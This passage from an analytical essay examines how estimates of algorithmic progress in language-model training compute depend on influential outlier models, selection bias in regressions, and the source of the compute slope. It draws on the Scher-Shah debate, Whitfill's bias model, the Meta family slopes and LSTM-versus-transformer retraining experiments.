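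Early versions of the analysis contained such errors. Epoch AI's database had wrong compute entries for Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, and these and a few other outliers had pushed the result to about 200× a year. Scher checked the models that most affected the lines and corrected some of the estimates by hand. This is a sensible use of influence, since it directs checking to the estimates where an error would change the result most. But the check starts from models already on the frontier, so it would miss a model that is absent because its compute estimate is too high.

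### The models at the ends of the lines

In a regression on date alone, the first and last models have the most leverage, which is very large when the frontier has only three to eight models. Bucket 10 is the clearest example because the slopes in Scher's tables are enough to reconstruct it. Its three models came out on 15 March 2023 (GPT-4), 18 July 2023 (the day Meta released its Llama 2 models) and 23 April 2024. A table restricted to "Confident" estimates omits GPT-4, and the slope between the two later models is only 0.06, so they used almost the same compute. For the three-model slope to be 1.85, GPT-4 must have used about 250 times as much compute as the July model.

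The slope in bucket 10 therefore comes entirely from the gap between GPT-4 and a much smaller model released four months later. Removing GPT-4 leaves a slope of 0.06, or 15% a year. Removing the April 2024 model leaves the same gap over only four months, which gives a slope of 7.0, or about ten million times a year. These two slopes match the extremes of the leave-one-out range. In the other three buckets that start with GPT-4, no single removal lowers the slope by more than 0.24, because the slope depends on more models.

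xAI's Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025, is the first model in bucket 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which falls in the same bucket but has far less estimated compute. As Scher notes, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. If the two had come out in the opposite order, Grok 3 would not be on the frontier. Removing Grok 3 lowers the slope from 4.48 to 3.52.

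Grok 3 probably affects the trend in more than its own bucket. Buckets 40 and 45 both end on 10 September 2025, very likely with the same model, but the fitted line falls by about 2.5 orders of magnitude in bucket 45 and by 0.8 in bucket 40. The difference comes mostly from how the buckets start. Bucket 40 starts four weeks earlier, on 20 January, with a model that used much less compute than Grok 3 and so keeps Grok 3 off the frontier. When Scher leaves out one model, the slope can jump from 1.22 to 4.22 in bucket 40, and from 1.41 to 3.98 in bucket 35, which starts on the same day. The most likely explanation is that Grok 3 becomes the first model in both buckets when the January model is left out.

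EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, is at the late end of bucket 25. It scores above 25 on the index, higher than GPT-4. Buckets 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, which suggests that EXAONE is the last model in all three. Removing one model lowers the trend in bucket 25 from 2.32 to 1.70 orders of magnitude a year, or from 210× to 50×. If EXAONE is that model, its unusually good score for its size accounts for a factor of four in the bucket's annual rate.

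xAI's Grok 4 has the most spectacular effect, although it is not in the main analysis because its compute estimate has a lower confidence grade. When Scher includes models with such estimates, Grok 4 opens buckets 50, 55, 60 and 65 on 9 July 2025. The slope of bucket 50 becomes 16.4 powers of ten a year, which is 2.65 × 10^16 times. The line itself falls by a less absurd 2.8 powers of ten, but it does so in 63 days, and the fit extends that to a full year.

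### How much the buckets share

The nine slopes are not independent evidence, because the nine buckets have only five different opening dates and four different closing dates. GPT-4 sets the opening date for four buckets. Buckets 15, 20 and 25 close on the same day, as do buckets 30, 35, 40 and 45. Every model that scores 45 also belongs to all the lower buckets, so one good score from a model trained with little compute can appear on several frontiers.

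In the leave-one-out table, the highest slope for bucket 30 is 1.413, which matches to three decimals the slope of bucket 35 with no models removed. We would expect this if removing the first model from bucket 30 left exactly the frontier of bucket 35. In that case, the two regressions differ by only one model, so their agreement tells us little.

The median is a better summary here than the weighted mean because one extreme bucket has little effect on it, but a model that affects four buckets at once can still shift it. When Scher adds the low-confidence models, Grok 4's four extreme slopes push the median from 1.21 to 1.85, or from 16× a year to 70×. The weighted mean hardly moves (1.76 to 1.74), but only because those four buckets have zero weight. The new median is the slope of bucket 10, which consists of GPT-4 and two other models.

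Using only "Confident" estimates changes the slopes of individual buckets much more than the averages. The weighted mean is 1.67 and the median 1.11, both close to the main results. But the slope of bucket 5 falls from 1.20 to 0.51 and that of bucket 10 from 1.85 to 0.06, while bucket 15 rises from 1.04 to 1.52 and bucket 20 from 0.93 to 1.61. Because these changes nearly cancel, the choice of data seems to barely matter if one looks only at the averages.

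Scher also plotted the slopes for buckets spaced one point apart, to show that fast progress is not limited to the high buckets. The closer spacing makes the plot smoother but adds no new models, so the buckets overlap even more.

### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, commented on the post that the results depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and on Grok 4 where the analysis included it. He thinks their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and he would estimate the rate of catching up to these models separately. He expected the method to give results similar to earlier work if they were excluded.

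Scher replied with his leave-one-out table. Llama 3.1-405B is on only one frontier, that of bucket 25, and isn't the most influential model there. Grok 3 is influential, but bucket 45 still has a slope of 3.5 without it. Buckets 30, 35 and 40, which have neither model on their frontiers, have slopes of 1.2 to 1.4. When he reran the whole analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64, or from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 1.21.

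Shah withdrew the claim and said he had not looked carefully enough at the leave-one-out results. He said EXAONE 4.0 1.2B was evidently another key point for bucket 25, and that he had no idea what was going on with that model. He still thought a change from 1.76 to 1.64 was large for two data points, and suspected that Grok 3 alone caused it.

The published numbers support that suspicion. Changing the slope of bucket 45 from 4.48 to 3.52, at its weight of 8 out of 68, lowers the weighted mean by 0.11, to 1.64. That is essentially the entire change, so Llama 3.1 contributes almost nothing. One model out of the 80 in the dataset therefore moves the headline estimate from 57× to 44× a year.

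Shah also objected that the wide spread of the results was a sign that the method is unreliable. With "Confident" estimates only, the bucket slopes convert to yearly factors from 1.15× to more than 19,000×, and the buckets that start with Grok 4 go far higher. Scher answered that the spread shows one can't be confident in any particular number, and that he isn't. His overall estimate is 20× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, much wider than the gap between 16× and 60×. He thinks the low end of the bucket results is still generally higher than the 3× he believed before.

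Shah ultimately called 16× to 26× a year reasonable, though maybe slightly high, and agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. He expects some overestimate because later models are more likely to have had training aimed at benchmarks, test questions leak into training text over time, and newer models reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning substitutes compute at the time of use, which the analysis does not count, for training compute.

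In the same exchange, Scher pointed out that the analysis leaves out proprietary models that lack good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's range. He thinks it plausible that o1 used less compute than Grok 3, in which case Grok 3 would never have been on the frontier and the trend in bucket 45 would be less steep. Shah expects such omissions to bias the estimate downwards in general, since the missing models may also be among the most efficient.

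### Are outliers driving the result?

In his appendix on leaving models out, Scher concludes that outliers are not a primary driver of the fast progress he reports, but he also lists as a limitation that the method is "highly sensitive to specific outlier models". Both statements are defensible because the first is about whether progress is fast and the second is about how fast it is.

His table supports a stronger version of his first claim. Removing one model can lower a bucket's slope no further than the minimum in the table. If every bucket were at its minimum, which no single removal could cause, the weighted mean would still be 1.34, or 22× a year, and the median of the nine slopes would be 0.96, or 9×. So no one model is responsible for the gap between these results and 3× a year.

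The precise figure has much less support. If every bucket were at its maximum, the weighted mean would be 3.03, or about 1,100× a year. Scher looked mainly at the lower limits because he worried that outliers had inflated the slopes, but the upper limits also matter for a claim about the size of the rate. In five of the nine buckets, removing the most influential model makes the line steeper.

Leaving out one model at a time can miss the joint influence of a group here too, and it can't detect an error common to many models, such as inflated scores for small reasoning models. Scher tested the influence of one group after a reader pointed out that Artificial Analysis had only estimated the scores of some older models. He restricted the data to models from July 2024 onwards, which removes GPT-4 and most of the estimated scores. The median was 1.22 and the weighted mean 1.85, so GPT-4's position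 at the start of four lines can't explain the overall result, although it explains bucket 10.

Scher also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba directly, without fitting a line. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later and took about 7.8 × 10^23, or 11 times less, yet it does better on the benchmarks when it reasons before answering. At that rate, the compute needed falls by about 47× a year. The base versions of the two models, before post-training, are very close in capability, so reasoning alone does not explain the drop in compute. Scher calculated both compute figures himself from the developer's technical reports, which removes one source of error. But he chose this pair partly because he expected it to show a large difference in compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small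 part of its parameters for each token, and another pair could have given a slower rate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had also tried the bucket method, in an appendix to their work on a common capability scale. They found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×, and considered the method unreliable. Scher disagrees with that judgement and with their preference for estimating the compute slope from a few model families. In both analyses, the estimates vary very widely between buckets, with a median between 10× and 20×.

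### The prediction for September 2026

Scher used his estimate to make a forecast, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. That model had an index score of 65.9 and used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used by any model to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah, who was willing to take the data at face value for this purpose, predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

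The date has passed, but the forecast can't be scored as written, because a score of 65 no longer means what it did. Soon after the post, version 4.0 of the index dropped three of the ten benchmarks and lowered the top score from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. Newer models then raised the top score, which reached 63 with Claude Opus 5 in early August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After two more revisions, the top score in version 4.3 was 53 on 7 September, three weeks before the deadline, so no model had reached 65 on that scale, however much compute it used. None of the ten original benchmarks remains in its original form in the current version.

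The forecast's starting point, a score of 65.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is also doubtful. Pandaily's November 2025 news report *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* gives the model a score of 57, and the ten benchmark results in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, average 57.1. The 65.9 probably belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2, a separate model that Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025 and that scored 66. If so, the forecast allowed ten months for the improvement instead of twelve, and a rate of 20× a year would produce only a 12-fold saving in ten months. The error does not affect the 60× figure, because V3.2-Exp is on the frontier only in buckets with zero weight.

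A fairer test would measure how much compute a model now needs to match DeepSeek's 2025 model. Small models have clearly improved a lot. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index. According to LLMBase, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 25.4 in July on an only slightly different version of the index. Qwen's model, with 27 billion parameters, therefore scored about twice as high as DeepSeek's, with 685 billion.

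It is unclear what this means for training compute, because Alibaba has not published a figure. At six operations per parameter per token, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would reach 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP after only about 1.2 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion. With that much text, the newer model would have used about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, only a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and above the upper limit of both forecasts. But it scores far higher than the target requires, so a smaller model trained with less compute may well have matched DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a page on its capability index, ranks the model 100th of 242, compared with 10th of 142 at its release. Many models have overtaken it, but the ranking does not show which of them used less compute.

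## When a model is off-trend for a reason

Shah objected to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B because he thought their developers used inefficient methods, not because he doubted the data. If he is right, the models' position relative to the compute trend is related to the quality of their methods, which a regression on compute and release date leaves out. Leave-one-out refits are meant to catch isolated errors, which can go in either direction. A habit shared by many developers would bias the estimate in one direction, and collecting more models would not average out the bias.

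The algebra of the regression implies that off-trend models determine the time coefficient. The rest of the argument depends on how developers behave. If they choose their compute knowing how good their methods are, off-trend models will tend to have better or worse methods than other models of the same date, and the time coefficient will absorb the difference.

### Whitfill's model

In his August 2025 note, Whitfill adds a term, ε, to the perplexity regression for how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the date implies. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with date. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that only the amount of training data, D, limits performance, so the parameter term and the irreducible loss both vanish. The true relationship is then

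ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε.

Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. If ε is unrelated to D, this only adds noise. Otherwise, the fit credits D with some of the effect of better or worse methods. In a large sample, the fitted return to data becomes β(1 + s), where

s = Cov(ln D, ε) / V

and V is the variance of log dataset size after removing its trend over time. If one model's training set is 1% larger than that of another model of the same date, its methods make its data go about s per cent further. The bias in β_year/β, the yearly growth of effective data, is

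−(β_year/β + g_D) × s / (1 + s),

where g_D is the yearly growth of log dataset size.

Whitfill's theorem is that the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. The regression therefore understates progress if better methods tend to be used with more data, and overstates it if they tend to be used with less. In the second case, models with small training sets do surprisingly well, so the regression underestimates the return to data and attributes more of the historical improvement to the passing of time. The theorem requires that datasets have grown, more data help, methods have improved, and s is above −1, since below −1 the fitted return to data would be negative.

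To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill took the publication dates and dataset sizes from the perplexity study and simulated losses from his own equation. He set the return to data at 0.37 and the true growth of effective data at 0.45 a year on a log scale, which he calls 45%. That growth rate is about half of what Ho and colleagues found. He then drew ε with a chosen correlation to log dataset size and fitted the regression without ε, repeating this 1,000 times for each correlation.

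| Correlation between method quality and dataset size | Estimated yearly progress | Implied doubling time for effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| 0 (true value) | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

The 93% is close to the 0.90 that the preprint's coefficients imply. The published rate could therefore come from a true rate half as fast and a moderate tendency for better laboratories to use less data. Solving the bias formula for the two simulated results gives an s with a magnitude of about 0.25, with datasets growing roughly 2.6× a year. An s of −0.25 means that a laboratory with ten times as much data as a contemporary uses it about 1.8 times less efficiently, which is not a large difference. Whitfill warns that the results depend on the distribution he assumed for ε, especially its variance, and says not to take the exact magnitudes too seriously.

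### Does compute depend on the quality of methods?

Whitfill bases the second premise on standard economics, arguing that a laboratory tries its methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a full run. Developers certainly run many experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models before Chinchilla. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies.

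The premise that developers choose D in light of their methods fits the perplexity data less well. Early models in that dataset often trained only on the benchmark's own text, which fixed D. The bias can still arise without a deliberate choice, because any correlation between compute and method quality among models of the same date produces it. For example, rich laboratories may have both more chips and better researchers.

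The sign of the correlation is harder to establish. Whitfill gives an argument for each direction. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because strong data engineering tends to go with algorithmic skill. Or good methods may reduce the need for scale. He imagines Anthropic so far ahead of xAI in algorithms that it could release a better model with modest data than xAI could with massive data. If Anthropic only wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to use more data. Shah's reading of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 fits this second pattern.

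Methods that work better at scale create a link of the first kind without any decision by developers. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy performance threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2017 budgets, the ratio is about 77. A developer with a large budget therefore gains more from the same innovation than one with a small budget, and a regression that assumes equal gains will count some of that advantage as an effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's rates of progress as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale.

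Some off-trend models are not unusual in quality. When a laboratory trains several sizes of a model with the same methods and data sources, the smallest is off trend only because the laboratory wanted a small model. It has the same ε as the larger models, so comparing them shows the return to scale without selection bias. The perplexity study limits the number of models per paper, which discards some of these comparisons.

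Selection probably inflates estimates of progress from datasets of recent frontier models, where a few developers are known for very large training runs. For the smaller and older models in the perplexity study, the correlation could just as easily be positive.

### The gap between fitted and experimental exponents

Whitfill compares two estimates of β to gauge the size and sign of the bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed have no selection bias, and he puts their estimate at around 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04 in their preprint. The gap suggests that s is negative. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so substituting 0.37 for 0.04 would reduce it by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress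 in AI* cites his note as arguing that progress may be overstated by about an order of magnitude, but doesn't mention this caveat.

The experimental figure comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published plot and refitted the scaling law, getting an exponent of 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues had got 0.285 because their optimiser stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found 0.353 for a different text collection, with the parameter and data exponents forced to be equal. Using 0.285 would lower Whitfill's factor from nine to seven, while using 0.366 with the 0.030 from the NeurIPS version of the perplexity study would raise it to 12. The experimental exponents are all far above the fitted one.

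Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. By Whitfill's formula, shrinking 0.37 to 0.04 requires s = −0.89. A model with ten times as much training text as a contemporary would then have methods that use the text nearly eight times less efficiently, so it would have only 1.3 times as much effective data. The factor of nine also depends on β_year being correct, but in his model a negative s inflates β_year too. If the true exponent were 0.37, correcting both of the preprint's coefficients would make β_year negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, and his simulation results suggest that they grew much faster. A negative β_year would mean that methods got worse between 2012 and 2023, which is very hard to believe and contradicts an assumption of his theorem.

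Ho and colleagues noticed the gap themselves and attribute it to the range of compute in their data. They compare their fit with two published scaling laws, one by Hoffmann and colleagues and an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues with a much smaller exponent. The two laws diverge strongly below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22, but have similar slopes in between. Most of the models with a known compute figure are in or close to that middle range, so it is hard to tell the exponents apart from these data. If they are right, the low exponent describes the slope in that range reasonably well, but extrapolating it to much larger models would be unsafe.

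Ho and colleagues also considered an explanation based on irreducible loss, but gave it little weight. The experimental exponent describes only the loss above this floor, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate at 1.82. The preferred perplexity equation has no floor, so its exponents must describe the decline of the whole loss, which is proportionally much slower. Adding a floor hardly changed the exponents, but the fit put that floor at zero, so this check reveals little about the effect of a floor near 1.8.

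A rough calculation suggests that the floor matters a lot. In Besiroglu and colleagues' equation, increasing a billion-parameter model's training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 10%, from 2.63 to 2.37. In the perplexity fit, ten times the data lowers the data term by 9%. That term is roughly half of the loss, so the loss falls by 4% or 5%. The predicted reductions therefore differ by a factor of about two here, although the exponents differ by a factor of nine. The difference is larger for smaller datasets, and the equations were fitted to different test texts, so selection could still account for part of it, but the factor of nine is much too high as an estimate of the bias.

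### Selection among the seven models

The seven-model example shows what selection bias looks like in the data. Suppose that S, the small recent model, comes from a lab with unusually good methods and really is 4 points better than its date implies. The on-trend model of the same date, with a hundred times as much compute, comes from a lab with weak methods and is 4 points worse. At 10 points for each power of ten of compute, 4 points correspond to 0.4 powers of ten, a factor of 2.5. The average quality of the two models is still normal for their date, as Whitfill's model requires.

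| Scores at the latest date | Time coefficient | Compute slope | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected (S 10, large model 30) | 5 | 10 | 7.2 months |
| S better, large model worse (14 and 26) | 6 | 8.2 | 4.9 months |
| S worse, large model better (6 and 34) | 4 | 11.8 | 10.7 months |

Whitfill's formulas reproduce these coefficients exactly. The fit overstates progress in the second row, where better methods go with less compute, and understates it in the third row, where they go with more.

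Every score and compute figure in the table is correct, so checking the records would not help. Deleting models doesn't help much either. In the second row, deleting S gives 7.5 months, close to the true value, but deleting B gives 3.3 months, and the diagnostics again don't show which to delete. Deleting S works only because B happens to have average methods for its date.

If selection also operates at the earliest date, leave-one-out refits do not reveal it. Suppose that B, the large early model, is 4 points worse than its date implies and the small on-trend model from the same date is 4 points better. The fit now gives a time coefficient of 7, a compute slope of 6.4 and a doubling time of 3.3 months, less than half the true value. Both S and B lie exactly on the fitted surface, so deleting either one changes nothing. Deleting any one of the seven models gives a doubling time between 3.2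 and 3.5 months. The estimate is wrong because the off-trend models all share the same bias, but an analyst would call it robust because no single model has much influence on it.

### When to remove a model

An influential model should stay in the dataset unless there is a specific reason to remove it that would also justify removing a model with no influence. The clearest reason is a wrong compute figure, which misplaces the model relative to the trend. The analyst should correct the figure if possible and otherwise remove the model.

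Whether to include a model distilled from a larger one depends on what the regression is meant to estimate. The distilled model's compute figure usually leaves out the training of the larger model, so it looks more efficient than it is. An estimate of pretraining efficiency should exclude it, as Ho and colleagues do, but an estimate of how quickly others can match a leader should probably include it, because learning from the leader's outputs is one way followers save compute. Public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled, and excluding only the known cases penalises developers for disclosing their methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of the main analysis of their capability scale, and got similar results when they included them.

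Contaminated training data is a good reason to remove a model, because it inflates the score. Specialised data is harder to judge. A model trained mainly on mathematics can score well for its compute on an index with many mathematics questions, without any advance in general methods. Removing it makes sense if the index is supposed to represent general ability, but the rule should then cover specialised models of every date, whether or not they fit the trend. Ho and colleagues' list also excludes models designed by automated architecture search and models that use a cache of recent text during prediction, because such techniques can change the best ratio of parameters to data. They chose these categories by technique, regardless of whether a model fitted the trend.

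The least convincing reason to remove a model is that its developer spent extra compute to offset weak methods. The model's compute and score are both correct, and the data should represent differences between developers. In the second row of the example, removing the large model with weak methods gives 5.6 months, well short of 7.2, because the data still include S, which has unusually good methods. Removing both recovers the true value, but only because the remaining models all have average methods. Analysts usually infer that a developer's methods are weak from a poor score relative to compute, so a rule based on this selects models by their outcome. If analysts know more about the failings of recent laboratories than of older ones, the rule will remove more weak models from recent years and make progress look faster.

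Removing off-trend models can also worsen the bias among those that remain, because it shrinks V, the denominator of s.

### One rate or two

Shah proposed keeping the inefficient leaders but reporting separate figures for catching up with them and for catching up with efficient ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because a combined figure describes neither case. Suppose, as in the example, that methods improve by 0.5 powers of ten a year, or 3.2×, and that an inefficient leader's methods are 0.4 powers of ten worse than average for its date. A follower with average methods could match it on the same day with 2.5 times less compute, and after two years would need 25 times less, equivalent to 5× a year. If the leader's methods were instead 0.4 powers of ten better than average, the follower would need more compute than the leader for almost ten months. After two years it would need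 only four times less, or 2× a year.

The separate figures would help in estimating how long a particular leader's advantage will last. But they aren't two rates of algorithmic progress, because methods improve at 3.2× a year in both cases. The figures differ because of a one-time gap in efficiency, which affects the annual rate less over longer periods. Over one month, catching up with the inefficient leader would look like progress of about 200,000× a year. Reporting the gap and the rate separately would avoid this, although estimating the gap requires knowing how efficient the leader was.

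One reason to keep every model in a single estimate is that some developers are more efficient than others, and nobody knows in advance which kind will lead next. Sorting leaders into two groups also leaves less data for each estimate when data are already scarce, and the labels depend on the same scores that the regression is meant to explain. Keeping every model is therefore the better default for a joint regression on compute and date, although it doesn't remove selection bias. Analysts can report separate results for any group they have good independent reasons to treat differently.

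Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their methods. A good instrument would be hard to find, since a shortage of chips, for example, reduces compute but may also push developers to improve their methods. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise, and call for more experimental evidence. Experiments that hold methods fixed can already supply the compute slope, so the regression's results depend less on the off-trend models.

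## Taking the compute slope from other evidence

Analysts can estimate the compute slope separately from the time coefficient, using models that differ in compute but share their methods. They can then treat that slope as known and attribute the variation left after accounting for compute to the release date.

In the seven-model example, suppose an analyst already knows that ten times the compute adds 10 points. Subtracting 10c from each score leaves only the effect of the date, so the time coefficient is an ordinary slope on date:

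γ = Σt(y − 10c) / Σt²

With S wrongly scored 14, this gives a time coefficient of 98/18, or 5.4, and a doubling time of 6.6 months. The joint regression gave a coefficient of 6 and a doubling time of 5.4 months, and the true values are 5 and 7.2 months. Each point of error in S's score now moves the time coefficient by 2/18 instead of 2/8, so S has less than half its former influence. The on-trend models also help, since the newest of them has the same date as S and therefore the same weight.

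The estimate now depends on the imported slope, however. If all seven scores are correct but the analyst imports a slope k instead of 10, the time coefficient becomes 5 + (10 − k) × 10/18.

| Imported slope | Time coefficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.1 | 4.7 months |
| 10 (true value) | 5 | 7.2 months |
| 12 | 3.9 | 11.1 months |

A 20% error in the slope does more damage here than the 4-point error in S did. S and B would again be the best evidence of the mistake, because with a slope of 8 the fit misses each of them by 2.2 points, in opposite directions, and misses every on-trend model by less.

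### Slopes within model families

Ho, Denain and colleagues use this method for their common capability scale. They write a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is its training compute in FLOP and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. To keep C constant while b rises by Δb, k ln F has to fall by Δb, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They take k from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. With that k they calculate b for all the other models, and then measure how fast b rises over time among models that were the most capable at release.

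Three families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 capability units. For comparison, GPT-5 is about 1.05 units above the original GPT-4. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, halving every 4.6 months. The reported range is 1× to 50× a year. Using the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones raises the estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

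They prefer this method because differences within a family reflect only the effect of compute. Their main analysis leaves out distilled models. Including them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and changes k only to 0.1625 and the central estimate only to 5× a year.

### Twelve models set the slope

The choice of family matters much more. The table shows the paper's estimates for the most capable models, except for the last row, which comes from a regression on all models.

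| Where the compute slope comes from | k | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| LLaMA 2 alone | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA alone | 0.18 | 5× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× |
| LLaMA 3.1 alone | 0.12 | 20× |
| Joint regression on compute and date | about 0.12 (implied) | 20× |

A short calculation shows why the rate depends so strongly on k. The most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year in total. If better methods account for 0.297 of that, more compute accounts for the remaining 0.25. At k = 0.168, this means that ln F grows by about 1.5 a year (4.5×). With that growth held fixed, b rises by 0.55 − 1.5k a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.55/k − 1.5) a year. This formula gives 3.5×, 4.7× and 22× for LLaMA 2, LLaMA and LLaMA 3.1, close to the published 4×, 5×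 and 20×. As in the joint regression, the data determine the total improvement well, and nearly all the disagreement is about how to divide it between methods and compute.

The paper doesn't test leaving out one family, but the same formula approximates the result. Without LLaMA 3.1, the estimate falls from 6× to 4× a year. Without LLaMA it rises to 7×, and without LLaMA 2 to 9×. Influence has therefore moved from off-trend models to the models that set k, especially the smallest and largest in each family. If a family has four models evenly spaced in log compute, the smallest and largest each provide 45% of the information about the slope. Six models across the three families would then provide 90% of the evidence for k.

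The published intervals understate this uncertainty. For each family, Ho, Denain and colleagues calculate the interval from the scatter of b over time and treat k as known, although it is estimated from four points. The mean of the three slopes (0.18, 0.20 and 0.12) has a standard error of 0.024. With only three families, a 95% interval for the mean slope runs from about 0.06 to 0.27, assuming slopes are normally distributed across families. Under the formula above, the rate could be anywhere from under 2× to over 1,000× a year.

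The low slope of LLaMA 3.1 puzzled them. Distilling the smaller models from the larger ones would have flattened the line, but as far as they know, Meta did not do this. They trust the estimate less than the other two but rightly keep it, because they have no strong reason to drop it. The slope from any such family may also be too low. If a developer trains every size on the same amount of text, compute varies only through the number of parameters, so the slope leaves out the gain from more data. This makes k too low and estimated progress too fast.

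Scher objected that Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the bucket method for lack of data, yet based k on even fewer models. The objection is fair about the slope. Their own bucket analysis covers ten overlapping capability ranges, each 0.3 units wide and containing 6 to 12 models. But its two fastest rates, 400× and 300×, come from neighbouring buckets that overlap by two thirds, so the extra models add less evidence than they would if the buckets did not overlap. Family slopes are imprecise mainly because there are so few families, while the bucket method also depends on which developer happened to reach a capability first.

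Two other calculations in the same paper help to check the result. Estimating k from all models without regard to date gives 0.22, which is too high because larger models also tend to have later methods, so the resulting 2.7× a year is probably too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues also measured how fast capability rose among models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference level, which does not require k. The median was about 0.4 units a year, against 0.3 in the main analysis, but the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. Converting 0.4 units into compute does require k, and using k = 0.168 gives about 11× a year.

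A simpler version of the method compares just two models. Anson Ho, the first author of both the perplexity study and the capability-scale paper, describes one such comparison in Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Ho converts the difference in scores into a rate of 2× to 5× a year, using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Those models come from different years, so the slope probably includes some progress in methods, which would bias the rate downwards.

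### Retraining old recipes

Experiments can provide the slope without depending on which models developers chose to release. Researchers can create off-trend models on purpose by training an old recipe with a lot of compute, like B, or a recent recipe with little compute, like S.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained models using three recipes. The first was an LSTM that followed good practice from before the transformer. The second was a "Retro" Transformer with an early activation function, normalisation method, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The third was a "Modern" Transformer with current versions of those four components. All three used the same web text and tokenizer, with 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters and the largest had between 20 and 29 million. For each architecture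 they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, so that poor tuning would not make a method look worse than it was. They fitted L − 1.9 = A / C^α to the best runs at each level of compute C, where L is the loss and 1.9 is the irreducible loss.

| Recipe | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

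The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly. The compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer's loss grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

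They take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and at that budget the extrapolated gain since 2012 is 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and data for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The overall gain is equivalent to 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× in the perplexity regression. At the performance of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, the changes they tested come to 7.9×. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers raises that to about 76×.

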